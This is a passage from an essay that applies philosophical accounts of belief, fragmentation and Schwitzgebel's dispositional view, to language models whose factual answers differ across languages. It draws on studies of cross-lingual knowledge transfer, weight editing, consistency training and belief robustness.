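|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 24.1 |
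| All sentences with the subject removed | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Only sentences with both subject and answer removed | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Complete | 59.7 | 32.1 |

The model without any Persian text (first row) was right on 26.0% of all the facts, so the baseline for the test is 26.0% rather than the 20% that five options would suggest. The 15.5-point gap in the second row doesn't arise just because the facts a model knows in English are easier to guess in Persian. If it did, the first row would have a similar gap, and its gap is only 3.4 points. The smaller amount of text doesn't explain the drop from the last row to the second either, since removing a similar amount of unrelated Persian text made no real difference.

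So some facts transfer from English to Persian. If the model guesses right on 24.4% of the facts that don't transfer, then about a fifth of the facts it got right in English did transfer (15.5 ÷ 75.6). This figure is rough because some of the right English answers were also lucky guesses.

Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned a subject. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions transferred at close to the floor, while those about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached 46–51%. An obscure bridge would probably fall into the first group.

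However, deleting every mention of Einstein also deletes his Persian name, so the model may, like Pierre, fail to link the two names. Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences that revealed none of the facts, and overall accuracy in Persian fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. They suggest that the model formed a shallow, Persian-only idea of each subject, or that the repetitive sentences harmed it. A sentence that doesn't indicate who a name refers to also does little to link it to an English name. The experiment therefore shows that transfer is limited, but not whether the model failed to transfer the facts or to link the names.

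### How much a fact in one language is worth in another

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, controlled what their models read even more closely by inventing the facts. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of two languages and added 2,048 fictional facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and they used every combination of these numbers. They then fitted this equation to the models' accuracy on questions in language A:

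$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

$N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each language, so $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the gains in accuracy from one more appearance in that language. The score is $100 \times \beta_B / \beta_A$, averaged over both directions. It is 100% if reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the language of the question, and 0% if it doesn't help at all.

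For English and Arabic, a model with 360 million weights scored 0.9%, which means it had to read a fact about 110 times in one language to gain as much as from a single reading in the other. A model with 7 billion weights scored 5.9%, so it needed about 17 readings.

To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English with the same vocabulary and grammar. Every token had a different ID in the second copy, so nothing in the input connected a word to its counterpart. The transfer scores were −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one, which they treat as no transfer. The small model had learned a similar structure for each copy without matching the words between them. When they forced half of the internal numbers representing each word to be the same in both copies, the score rose to 82.7%.

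A version of this also helped with real languages. Replacing each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, raised the small model's score from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary, which gave the two languages the same words but with different meanings, the score was only 3.0%.

These results are the closest to what we would expect from full separation, and Gaber and colleagues describe such a model as storing the same fact twice. They measured the model's answers, not how it stores facts, so it is still possible that the model stores each fact once and has only a very weak route to it from Arabic. But if the weak route were the whole problem, a little training in Arabic should have been enough to open it for facts that had already appeared many times in the English training data. The English training would then have improved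 the Arabic answers for those facts, but the small model scored only 0.9%, so any such effect was probably small.

The doubt about names in the Persian experiment applies here too. A model trained on two copies of English is given no indication that the two Cultramives are one company. When both languages used the same names, as in the experiments by Blum and colleagues, some models transferred every fact. What looks like separate storage of facts may therefore partly be a failure to recognise that two texts are about the same thing. Large commercial models also can't be as thoroughly divided as these small ones, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a transfer score of 77.0% on ECLeKTic.

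### Editing a fact in English

Researchers can also change a model's answers by editing its weights directly. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how far edits made in English and other languages carried over between languages, using three methods called ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. All three treat part of a layer as a memory, in which the subject of a question produces a key and the key produces a value that leads to the answer. Each method computes a value that would lead to the new answer, then changes the weights so that the key produces it, while disturbing other facts as little as possible. ROME edits one fact at a time, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit many. AlphaEdit also restricts the change to parts of the memory that existing facts hardly use.

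The table shows the effect of English edits on one set of facts. Each number is the average change in the natural logarithm of the new answer's probability divided by the old answer's. Zero means no effect, and each unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

| Method and model | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.20 |
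| AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| AlphaEdit, Gemma 3 4B | 13.81 | 12.62 | 8.64 | 9.85 | 6.06 |

In Llama, AlphaEdit multiplied the ratio by about 2,600 in English and 100 in German, but only by 1.3 in Hindi. This looks like separation between English and Hindi. In Gemma, the same method had a huge effect in every language, which looks like a shared store. But Gemma's results are odd in other ways. Edits made in Urdu shifted its English answers by 12.8 and its Urdu answers by only 1.9, and on a second set of facts, English edits hardly changed its English answers at all. So the wide spread may come from a blunt edit and not from a shared fact. (MEMIT did badly even in English, so its failures in other languages don't mean much.)

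Verma and colleagues also report how often the new answer was more probable than the old one after an edit. For ROME on Llama, this was 50% in Hindi. The average shift in Hindi was about zero, so this figure does not mean that half of the edits carried over. More likely, the new answer was already more probable for many of the Hindi questions, so the model had no correct Hindi belief for the edit to change.

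They trace the failures to two causes. The Hindi question may not produce a key similar enough to the English one to trigger the edit, or the edit may push the value in a direction that doesn't lead to the new answer in Hindi. Let $r_1$ be the change that the English edit makes, $r_2$ the change that a Hindi edit would make, and $\alpha$ the fraction of $r_1$ that the Hindi question triggers. The shortfall is $g = r_2 - \alpha r_1$. If we split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$, which is $\gamma r_1$, and a part at right angles to it, $r_2^{\perp}$, we get:

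$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^{\perp}\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

For ROME on Llama in Hindi, $\alpha$ is 0.025, $\gamma$ is 0.231 and the relative length of the part at right angles is 0.901. The two terms are then about 0.04 and 0.81, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the difference in direction. When Verma and colleagues trained the model to produce similar keys in different languages, $\alpha$ rose to 0.618, but the edits worked no better in Hindi than before.

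Verma and colleagues found a similar mismatch within English, so the mismatch for Hindi may not mean that Hindi has its own entry for each fact, which needs its own edit. For 21 facts, the relative length of the part at right angles was 0.72 when they only reworded the English sentence and 0.83 when they reversed it, from "The capital of X is Y" to "Y is the capital of X". It was also 0.83 for German, and 0.94 for Hindi. If the German figure showed that German has separate entries, the English one would show that each direction of an English sentence has separate entries too. Perhaps each direction does, much as Jack could get from his neighbour's name to her apartment but not back. In that case, language is only one of the things that divide the model's information.

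Editing a fact also can't show whether a model stores it once or separately for each language, though correcting the fact through training might. ROME changes what the edited layer outputs when a key resembles the English one, but it doesn't erase the old answer. A model that keeps giving the old answer in Hindi could therefore be using a single old entry that the edit bypassed. Verma and colleagues caution that their results don't rule out shared representations, and that the layer they edit may not be where the model stores the fact.

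### Training a model to agree with itself

Trainers can change one fact, or they can reward a model for giving the same answers in all languages. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared four training methods on two models with 7 billion weights, using 58,807 facts in twelve languages. One method, DCO, trains a model to give the answer options similar probabilities in every language. Another, a variant of GRPO, has the model answer each question in all twelve languages. The model gains a point for each right answer, loses half a point for an answer that isn't among the options, and gets a bonus point if all twelve are right.

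Before this training, OLMo 2 was right in all twelve languages on only 1.7% of the test facts, and Qwen 2.5 on 5.3%. DCO raised these figures the most, to 6.4% and 11.8%. But it also raised the share of facts on which OLMo consistently gave a wrong answer, from 1.5% to 4.1%.

GRPO did less for agreement but more for recall. On open questions, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 47.7% to 57.1% in the languages used in training, and from 35.8% to 44.0% in ten others. Training the model on the right answers instead raised accuracy by 2.8 and 4.1 points, respectively. Von Rad and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the training facts, so GRPO can't have taught the model the answers. They conclude that the problem is more unreliable access to knowledge than a lack of it. This seems right for many of these facts, although some of the improvement is general, since OLMo also got better in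 English.

This training changes the model, so consistent answers afterwards don't show whether the original model had one belief or two. If the bridge model answered 1894 in Hindi after training, the training might have strengthened a weak route to a single entry, or built a new route from Hindi to a German store.

### Showing a model both of its answers

PolyFact training isn't defragmentation in Egan's sense, because the model is never shown that its answers conflict. GRPO favours the correct answer because that answer is rewarded, not because the model compared two dates and chose one. A more direct test would be to tell the bridge model, in a new conversation, that it has answered both 1894 and 1912, and ask which is right. Mizumoto and colleagues did something like this with Copilot, and its corrections varied.

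A single reply wouldn't show why the model chose one date over the other, so the tester should vary the language of the conversation, the order of the dates, and which language the tester says each date came from. If the model chooses 1894 in German and 1912 in Hindi, presenting both dates hasn't resolved the conflict, and each fragment still controls the answer in its own language. If the model always chooses the date mentioned first, the choice reflects the prompt and not its beliefs. If it always chooses the date attributed to German, even when the tester swaps the attributions, it may be making a sensible judgement about which sources to trust, but the choice doesn't depend on what it has stored about the bridge. The best evidence that 1894 has more support in the model would be that it chooses 1894 under all these variations.

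Even then, the result wouldn't last, because the bridge model's weights stay fixed. Lewis changed his beliefs about Princeton for good, but the next person to ask the model in Hindi will probably get the answer 1912 again. A permanent correction requires further training or an edit, and in models like those above, a correction made only in German might not change the Hindi answers.

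## Partly believing: the dispositional account

On the fragmentation account, the bridge model has full beliefs, one for each language. On the alternative account, the model neither fully believes nor simply fails to believe that the bridge opened in 1894. It meets some of the requirements for that belief but not the rest, so the best description of the model lists what it has and what it lacks.

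Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defends this kind of description for people. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, such as the tendency of salt to dissolve in water. On his account, believing something is nothing more than having enough of the right dispositions. One of his examples is Joe's belief that there is beer in his fridge, which involves three kinds of disposition:

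- Behavioural dispositions. Joe will say there is beer if someone asks, and will go to the fridge when he wants one.
- Phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences. Joe will feel surprised if he opens the fridge and finds no beer.
- Cognitive dispositions, which are tendencies to enter mental states that aren't just experiences. Joe will conclude that there is something in the fridge.

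Together, these make up the dispositional profile of the belief, which Schwitzgebel calls a "dispositional stereotype". Nobody could list everything in it, but people largely agree on the central items. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that the person has the belief. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to character traits. Being hot-tempered, for example, consists only of tendencies such as getting angry quickly and cooling down slowly.

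People often fail to act on a belief for reasons that don't count against their having it. Joe may keep quiet about the beer because he is stingy, or because a gunman has ordered him to. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions. He thinks no rule can settle which departures from the profile are excused, but he says we weigh how widely we can expect the person to depart from it and how much the departure matters for our purposes.

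### Ellen and Geraldine

Ellen studied Spanish for four years at school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. She would reject the general claim if she thought of such a word, but she usually doesn't.

Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies this to her husband and criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs. But she is afraid and suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes.

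Schwitzgebel argues that we could know everything about these two women and still be unable to say either that they believe these things or that they don't. Each is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, so he doubts that a middling credence describes them. He writes that once we have described their dispositions, "there are no further facts to report".

A simple answer can still be good enough for a particular purpose. We can say that Ellen believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but we shouldn't say so if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes when she speaks.

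Schwitzgebel suggests that Kripke's Pierre may also be a case of in-between belief. Pierre says in English that London is ugly but denies it when someone says it in French, so he only partly matches the profile for believing that London is ugly. We can therefore call someone an in-between believer without first deciding whether the two answers contradict each other. But the label covers very different cases. Telling Pierre that Londres is London would make his answers agree, while a bridge model that already links the two names would need something else.

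### Belief* in a language model

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel extends his account to AI systems. He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether such systems are conscious. He therefore defines belief* without phenomenal dispositions, using only behaviour and cognitive states that behaviour defines. A language model might have the belief* that P if it meets these conditions:

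1. It consistently outputs P, or something similar, when someone asks about P directly.
2. It frequently outputs P, or something similar, when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know P, or denies anything that plainly follows from P.
4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q more likely later.
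5. These dispositions stay fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence against P.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then correctly listed iron and cobalt as the next two elements and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes said waffles were better than eggs and sometimes said the opposite. He concluded that the language models of the time didn't generally meet the conditions. He made an exception for widely shared knowledge, such as the capital of France, where he thought their answers were probably stable enough for belief*.

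Both models are now old, so these particular mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. But his distinction between common and obscure facts still seems right for newer models. Calderon and colleagues found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often couldn't recall facts they had encoded unless they reasoned first, which violates the first condition. So whether a model believes* an obscure fact can depend on whether we count answers it reaches by reasoning, and the conditions don't specify whether we should.

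Bajpai and colleagues found that changing the language still makes a difference to Claude Opus 4.7's answers on ECLeKTic. So the 2025 verdict needs qualifying by topic and language. A recent model can meet all five conditions for the capital of France but fail the first for a bridge that only one language's Wikipedia covers.

### Scoring the bridge model

Schwitzgebel doesn't discuss language-divergent answers, so applying his conditions to the bridge goes beyond what he wrote. This table gives the result for the belief* that the bridge opened in 1894:

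| Condition | In German | In Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs P when asked | Met: 10 of 10 affirm, and 9 of 10 name 1894 | Not met: 2 of 10 affirm, and 1 of 10 names 1894 |
| Outputs P when it is relevant to something else | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rarely denies P | Met: no denials in 10 answers | Not met: 8 of 10 deny it, and 7 of 10 name 1912 |
| Draws consequences from P | Not tested | Not tested |
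| Stays stable without new evidence | Met across repeated questions | Not met: an instruction raises affirmations from 2 to 7 of 10 |

The model as a whole also fails the fifth condition, because its answer changes with the language of the question, and the language is not evidence about when a bridge opened.

The same test shows that the model doesn't believe* the opposite either. It denies P in eight out of ten Hindi answers, but in at most three out of ten after being told to recall the German article, and it never denies P in German. So it is in between about both P and its negation.

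The model affirms P in two of the three yes/no conditions, but this doesn't show that it is closer to believing* P, because the count depends on which conditions the tester included. If the model answered in twenty other languages as it does in Hindi, and the tester included those languages, it would affirm P in only a small share of the conditions. Schwitzgebel recommends asking only whether an ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand. A museum that uses the model to answer questions in German can say that the model believes* the bridge opened in 1894, but the organiser of a quiz in Hindi can't.

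Results from the two untested conditions could change the description considerably. If the model's other Hindi answers fit 1894, its dispositions are mixed within Hindi as well as between languages. If they fit 1912, its Hindi answers more closely match the profile for believing* 1912.

### Two ways to be in between

Schwitzgebel also uses "in-between" for a different reason. He thinks that conscious experience is part of what we care about when we say that people believe things. A system that behaves exactly like a believer but has no experiences would therefore be an in-between believer at best, although it would be a perfect example of a believer*. The two ways of being in between can occur separately:

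| Subject | Belief* that P | Belief that P |
|---|---|---|
| A model with no experiences that says 1894 in every language | Full | In between at best |
| The bridge model, if it has no experiences | In between | In between at best, with fewer of the dispositions |
| A bilingual person who answers as the bridge model does | In between | In between |

Better training in Hindi could turn the second subject into the first, but it wouldn't by itself settle whether the model has experiences. Discovering that the bridge model is conscious wouldn't make its answers agree. So the claim that language models have in-between beliefs is ambiguous, and an argument for one reading doesn't support the other. Only the partial match about P helps explain why answers differ between languages, so from here on "in between" means in between about belief*.

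### Whether a question in Hindi is an excuse

Schwitzgebel lists not understanding a language as one of the excusing conditions. If a guest asks Joe for a beer in a language he doesn't speak, his failure to offer one doesn't count against his belief. Once the guest switches to English, Joe behaves like a believer again. The bridge model also behaves like a believer in P once the tester switches to German, so perhaps we should excuse its Hindi answers in the same way.

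The excuse applies only if the model doesn't understand the Hindi question. A tester can check this with the control question from the discussion of fragments, about the age of another bridge. If the model answers it correctly, it understands dates, bridges and openings well enough in Hindi. Recent models also do almost equally well in school mathematics across languages, which suggests that they generally understand questions in languages where their recall is worse.

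Joe also differs from the bridge model in what he does when he doesn't give the expected response. He looks blank or asks the guest to repeat the question, while the model names another year. A failure to understand explains silence well, but not why the model names 1912 seven times out of ten.

Schwitzgebel gives a broader reason to reject the excuse in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. He points out that we could save any generalisation by excusing every exception, and suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation less useful. If we say that the model believes* the bridge opened in 1894, but excuse its answers in every language where it gets the date wrong, our statement doesn't help us predict what it will answer in any given language.

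Half-understood questions are harder to classify. Schwitzgebel says that excuses form a spectrum, and that conditions such as distraction or ignorance of related topics tend to make it vague what someone believes. A model with weak Hindi might recognise the name of the bridge and the word for "open" but miss that the question is about a date. Its answers would then count only a little against the belief*. Llama 3.1 8B is probably such a case in the SWORD test, since it doesn't officially support Korean and called most of the statements true. But if the bridge model passes the test about the other bridge, its Hindi answers count fully against the belief*.

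### Other things that change a model's answers

Models can also contradict themselves when the tester changes something other than the language. Several groups have measured how stable a model's beliefs are under such changes, and their tests correspond closely to the conditions for belief*.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, adopt a behavioural view of belief and cite Schwitzgebel's conditions. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. They counted a model that said yes to the first two questions as coherent if it also said yes to the third. Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and the most coherent, but there was no clear trend across models. This is a weak test of inference, because a model may know that blackbirds have wings without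 inferring it. Ward and colleagues also say that question answering gives a narrow view of what a model believes.

They also distinguish stationary traits, which stay the same throughout a conversation, from reflective traits, which mirror what the model has said so far. Truthfulness was stationary in some settings and reflective in others. This is a reason to ask the bridge model each question in a new conversation.

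In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can give the same answer every time without having a robust belief. When they added misleading context to 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after other AI agents in the conversation agreed on Palis.

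To predict which answers would hold up, they collected 2,000 facts and wrote about eight related questions for each. These covered things that the fact presupposes, things that it implies, and things on the same theme. Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines the answers:

$$S = \hat{p}(q^*) \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}(q_i)\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $\hat{p}(q^*)$ is the share of right answers to the main question, and $\hat{p}(q_i)$ is the share for related question $i$. If a model gets the main question right 90% of the time, one related question right 90% of the time, and another right 40% of the time, it scores 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.54.

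Among facts that the models had always answered correctly, Xu and colleagues compared the 35% that scored highest on this measure with the 35% that scored lowest. When other agents gave misleading input, the standard Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the high-scoring facts and 28.8 points on the low-scoring ones. For a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, the falls were 11.3 and 22.6 points. So a correct answer is more robust if the model also gets related questions right. These falls were much smaller than the one in the first experiment, which suggests that robustness depends heavily on the kind of pressure.

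But giving in to pressure doesn't always count against belief*. The fifth condition allows a model to change its answer when it gets new evidence, and agreement among several other agents is some evidence. Some of the tests avoid this problem because the other agents only mention true facts about a different person and never answer the question. Changing the language of the question avoids the problem completely.

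The measure can also miss divided belief, because it checks whether answers are correct, not whether they are consistent with each other. If the bridge model always said in Hindi that the bridge opened in 1912 and had been open for 38 years in 1950, it would score zero, just like a model that picked dates at random. To look for a Hindi fragment, a tester would have to score the related answers against 1912 as well as 1894.

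In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen open models with a method called P-StaT. They asked the models whether true statements, such as that Surat is in India, were true, false or neither. They then asked again after presenting 100 statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others were about invented things that the models couldn't have read about, such as that Norminsk is in Jamoates. The invented statements made models withdraw up to 36.3% of their correct "true" judgements, more than the fictional ones did.

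Dies and colleagues ran a second version of the test with probes, which are small classifiers that they trained on a model's internal states to recognise true statements. When they trained the probes to count invented statements as true, up to 32.7% of the earlier "true" verdicts disappeared. But this changed the probe, not the model, so the result concerns how the model represents the statements rather than what it is disposed to say. The figure from the prompts is the relevant one for belief*. That figure is also a maximum, and most of the results were smaller.

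### Whether language is a special divider

These results make it harder to treat language as the only thing that divides an otherwise unified believer, since a model can lose a correct answer without any change of language. Verma and colleagues found something similar inside Llama, where even rewording an English sentence changed the direction in which an edit would have to push the model. But the sizes of these effects aren't comparable with those from the multilingual benchmarks. Xu and colleagues designed their tests to mislead the model, while a translated question is an ordinary request.

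A fair comparison would use the same model and the same fact, and would vary both the wording and the language. In the bridge example, the share of answers that favour 1894 is 1.0 and 0.9 for the two German questions, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the two Hindi ones. We can then divide the average difference between languages by the average difference within a language:

$$\frac{\text{average difference between questions in different languages}}{\text{average difference between questions in the same language}} = \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 8$$

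A ratio near 1 would mean that translating the question has no more effect than rewording it. The ratio in this example is 8, so language is clearly the main source of the differences between answers. Blum and colleagues used a similar comparison, the unification score, for a model's internal states. In the bridge example, however, the instruction to recall the German article also has a large effect.

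Even if real ratios turn out much lower, people who speak only one language will find instability across languages harder to detect than other kinds. A person who gets a strange answer will often reword the question, and if the model errs more or less at random across wordings, a few attempts will usually expose the error. But someone who speaks only Hindi will put every version of the question in Hindi, so if the error depends on the language, repeated attempts will seem to confirm 1912.

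### What a profile leaves unexplained

Many philosophers think that beliefs are representations stored in the mind that cause the behaviour in a dispositional profile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that a scientific account of belief requires looking for these causes. Moore and Botterill (2023) develop this objection in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, where they sort Schwitzgebel's examples of in-between belief by their causes.

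Calling people in-between believers hides the differences between several types of case. In one, you could once name your university friend Konstantin instantly, but twenty years later you can only pick his name from a list. Moore and Botterill say you still have the belief stored but have trouble accessing it. In another, Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but elsewhere he treats religion as a metaphor and doesn't defend it in debates. They say he has two conflicting beliefs, and his circumstances determine which one guides him. They attribute a third type of case to a conflict between a conscious belief and a habit or some other state outside consciousness.

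This objection is a strong one for the bridge model, because all three explanations could apply. The model might fail to retrieve 1894 in Hindi and guess, it might have stored two dates, or it might have stored 1894 but habitually say no in Hindi. A habit can't explain all of its answers, but either of the other two explanations could. Anyone correcting the model needs to know which explanation is right. If the model has stored 1912, the correction has to compete with a learned answer, while a guess may disappear as soon as retrieval improves.

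Schwitzgebel does not object to research on such causes, but he thinks it explains how particular creatures come to have beliefs, not what belief is. He imagines an alien with a mind built completely differently from ours. It recoils from a pair of plaid dungarees, would never buy them except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. We would naturally say it believes they are hideous, whatever is going on inside it. He adds that we ask what people believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and infer. An account based on human architecture would rule out belief in aliens and AI systems before anyone looked at how they behave.

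This is a good reason not to define belief by human architecture, but a defender of representations doesn't have to define it that way. Researchers can look for stored dates in a language model with methods suited to language models, as Lu and colleagues did for other facts. The alien example shows that different causes can support the same belief, but those causes may still help explain the belief. So the reply defends the dispositional account as a view of what we mean by belief, but Moore and Botterill can still say that representations explain why a dispositional profile splits where it does.

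Moore and Botterill also argue that most beliefs have no profile of their own, because what people do depends on everything else they believe and want. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may get up or go back to sleep, and Socrates drank from his cup although he believed it contained hemlock. For historical facts, such as that Napoleon died on St Helena, they find only a thin "quiz-game" profile, in which people who want to be informative say yes when asked. Schwitzgebel accepts that we can't describe a belief's effects without mentioning other mental states. He thinks this would be a problem only if he were trying to reduce all talk of minds to talk of behaviour, which he isn't.

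The opening date of a bridge is a clear case of a quiz-game belief, but this part of the objection is weaker for language models than for people. Developers train chatbots to give informative answers, so a chatbot's output usually depends less on competing wants (though an instruction to play a part can have a similar effect). The profile is also less thin than it looks, because the belief* affects answers to questions about ages, engineers and memorial plaques. The objection does show that these questions matter, because if the tester asks only for the date, a match with the profile amounts to little more than a right answer.

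### Behaviour first, then the mechanism

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that research on the inside of language models can't identify beliefs unless it starts from behaviour. If so, such research may favour the view that beliefs are representations less than it seems to. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe can separate belief from mere acceptance, since both can guide what the model outputs. We normally tell the two apart by seeing what changes when the context or the stakes change. They also argue that if belief is fragmented, so that each context can bring out a different belief, a probe will struggle to reveal this and researchers have to observe the model in many contexts.

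Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would work out that birds fly. Researchers have to know about flight before they can ask what feathers contribute to it. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools, and the model's training and standing instructions. The language of the question could easily be added to that list.

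This supports testing belief by behaviour, but not the stronger claim that belief consists in behaviour. Friedman and Duede want to set aside whether models have mental states in the traditional sense, and expect studies of mechanisms to remain useful. Suppose a probe shows that the bridge model represents the Hindi version of P as true when it answers no. Someone who takes beliefs to be representations could say that the model believes P but fails to express it. On Schwitzgebel's account, this hidden state matters only if it affects what the model does or would do, for example by making it answer "56 years" when asked about 1950.

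The experiments on storage also suggest that research can go from behaviour to internal states or the other way round. Behaviour showed that models fail to recall facts in some languages. Lu and colleagues then added vectors to Llama's internal states and found that some of the missing answers were available, which the model's ordinary answers hadn't shown.

### In-between belief and fragments

The bridge model's access table contains much of the same information as a full description of the model's dispositions, so the two accounts may differ only in vocabulary.

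Schwitzgebel criticises several views that resemble fragmentation. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but consistently expects less of Black students in her unreflective reactions. He objects to the view that her belief shifts with the situation, because it leaves us unable to say what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. She can also have a biased reaction to a student's essay while agreeing with its argument for equality.

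This objection works against a view on which only the current situation counts, but not against Egan or Elga and Rayo, because a subject has its whole access table all the time. The bridge model's table has a German row and a Hindi row even when nobody is asking the model anything. Egan also allows two fragments to guide different kinds of behaviour at the same time, as when Ron plays good chess and gives bad advice.

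Another view is that part of Juliet believes in equality and part of her doesn't. Schwitzgebel asks how such parts would communicate and how much they would duplicate each other, and he thinks philosophers can't answer these questions by reflection alone. For language models, Gaber and colleagues and Blum and colleagues have begun to answer them with experiments. His worry is therefore a reason to be cautious about literal fragments, but it doesn't rule them out for language models.

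He also objects to saying simply that Juliet believes both things. To make sense of that claim, we have to add in which respects she acts like someone who believes in equality and in which she doesn't. He thinks that once we have said this, saying that she believes both only adds confusion. The same objection could be made to Lewis's looser standard, on which the bridge model believes both that the bridge opened in 1894 and that it didn't.

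But fragmentation predicts that the model's other Hindi answers will fit 1912, which doesn't follow from a list of dispositions or from in-between belief. Schwitzgebel says that belief talk is useful because people with some of the dispositions in a profile tend to have the others. When the match is only partial, we can't rely on this and have to find out which dispositions are missing, and why.

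The dispositional account works better than the fragmentation account when the model has no second coherent set of beliefs. A model that says 1894 in German and names a different year each time in Hindi is in between about P, but it has no Hindi fragment about the date. The same is true if it says in Hindi that it doesn't know. The dispositional account can also describe how answers vary within each language, which an access table of full beliefs leaves out.

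The two descriptions can therefore both be true of the same model. Schwitzgebel mentions a man called Tim, who is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends. It isn't quite right to say that Tim is stubborn or that he isn't, but we can describe him exactly by saying when he is stubborn and when he is compliant. Similarly, the bridge model as a whole can be in between believing and not believing P because it has two fragments, each of which closely matches a full profile in its own language.

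The accounts conflict only if their defenders make stronger claims about what belief is. Suppose the model has stored both dates and consistently uses one in German and the other in Hindi. For Bendaña and Mandelbaum, it would have two beliefs about the date, provided that stored dates in a model with fixed weights count as beliefs at all. Schwitzgebel would say that it has no determinate belief* about the date, because the dispositions for one date interfere with those for the other. They would disagree about whether a state that guides behaviour in only one language is integrated enough with the rest of the system to count as a belief, but this wouldn't affect what either side expects the model to answer in each language.

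## Weak belief, no belief, or several believers

We would not need fragmented or in-between belief to describe the bridge model if a simpler description fitted it. The model may just be unsure of the date. It may have no beliefs at all, and so none to divide. Or the German and Hindi answers may come from different believers, none of which holds both views.

### A single middling credence

Someone can accept that there are in-between states of belief and still think that degrees of belief describe them better than Schwitzgebel's dispositions do. Being 60% confident in a claim is a familiar example of such a state. There is also a worked-out theory of how confidence should affect choices, whereas nobody can list everything in a dispositional profile. Schwitzgebel doubts that a middling degree of belief fits Ellen or Geraldine, but a defender of degrees of belief can reply that their confidence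 rises and falls as different evidence comes to mind.

The bridge model's split between German and Hindi counts against a single credence in P only if we add an assumption about how credences turn into answers. The model affirms P in 12 of its 20 answers to the plain yes/no question, so the obvious single credence is 0.6. If a model with that credence said yes 60% of the time in both languages, it would almost never affirm P ten times out of ten in German and at most twice in Hindi. But a rate of saying yes isn't a credence, since a subject who is 60% confident and wants to be right should say yes every time.

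### Reading a credence from token probabilities

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose such a link. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible next token a probability. These probabilities concern words, not propositions, but we can get from one to the other by asking the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and looking at how it is disposed to reply:

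$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{\text{as}(p)}{\text{as}(p) + \text{ds}(p)}$$

Here $\text{as}(p)$ is the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", and $\text{ds}(p)$ is the total probability of replies that disagree. Dividing by their sum excludes evasive replies. If a model gives 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to saying that an AI can't comment, its credence is 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues think that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice.

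If a tester samples answers without adjusting the model's probabilities, the share of yes among yes and no answers estimates this ratio. For the bridge model, it is about 1 in German and 0.2 in Hindi. The method therefore finds two credences in one proposition. The figure of 0.6 is only their average, and it would change if the tester included other languages.

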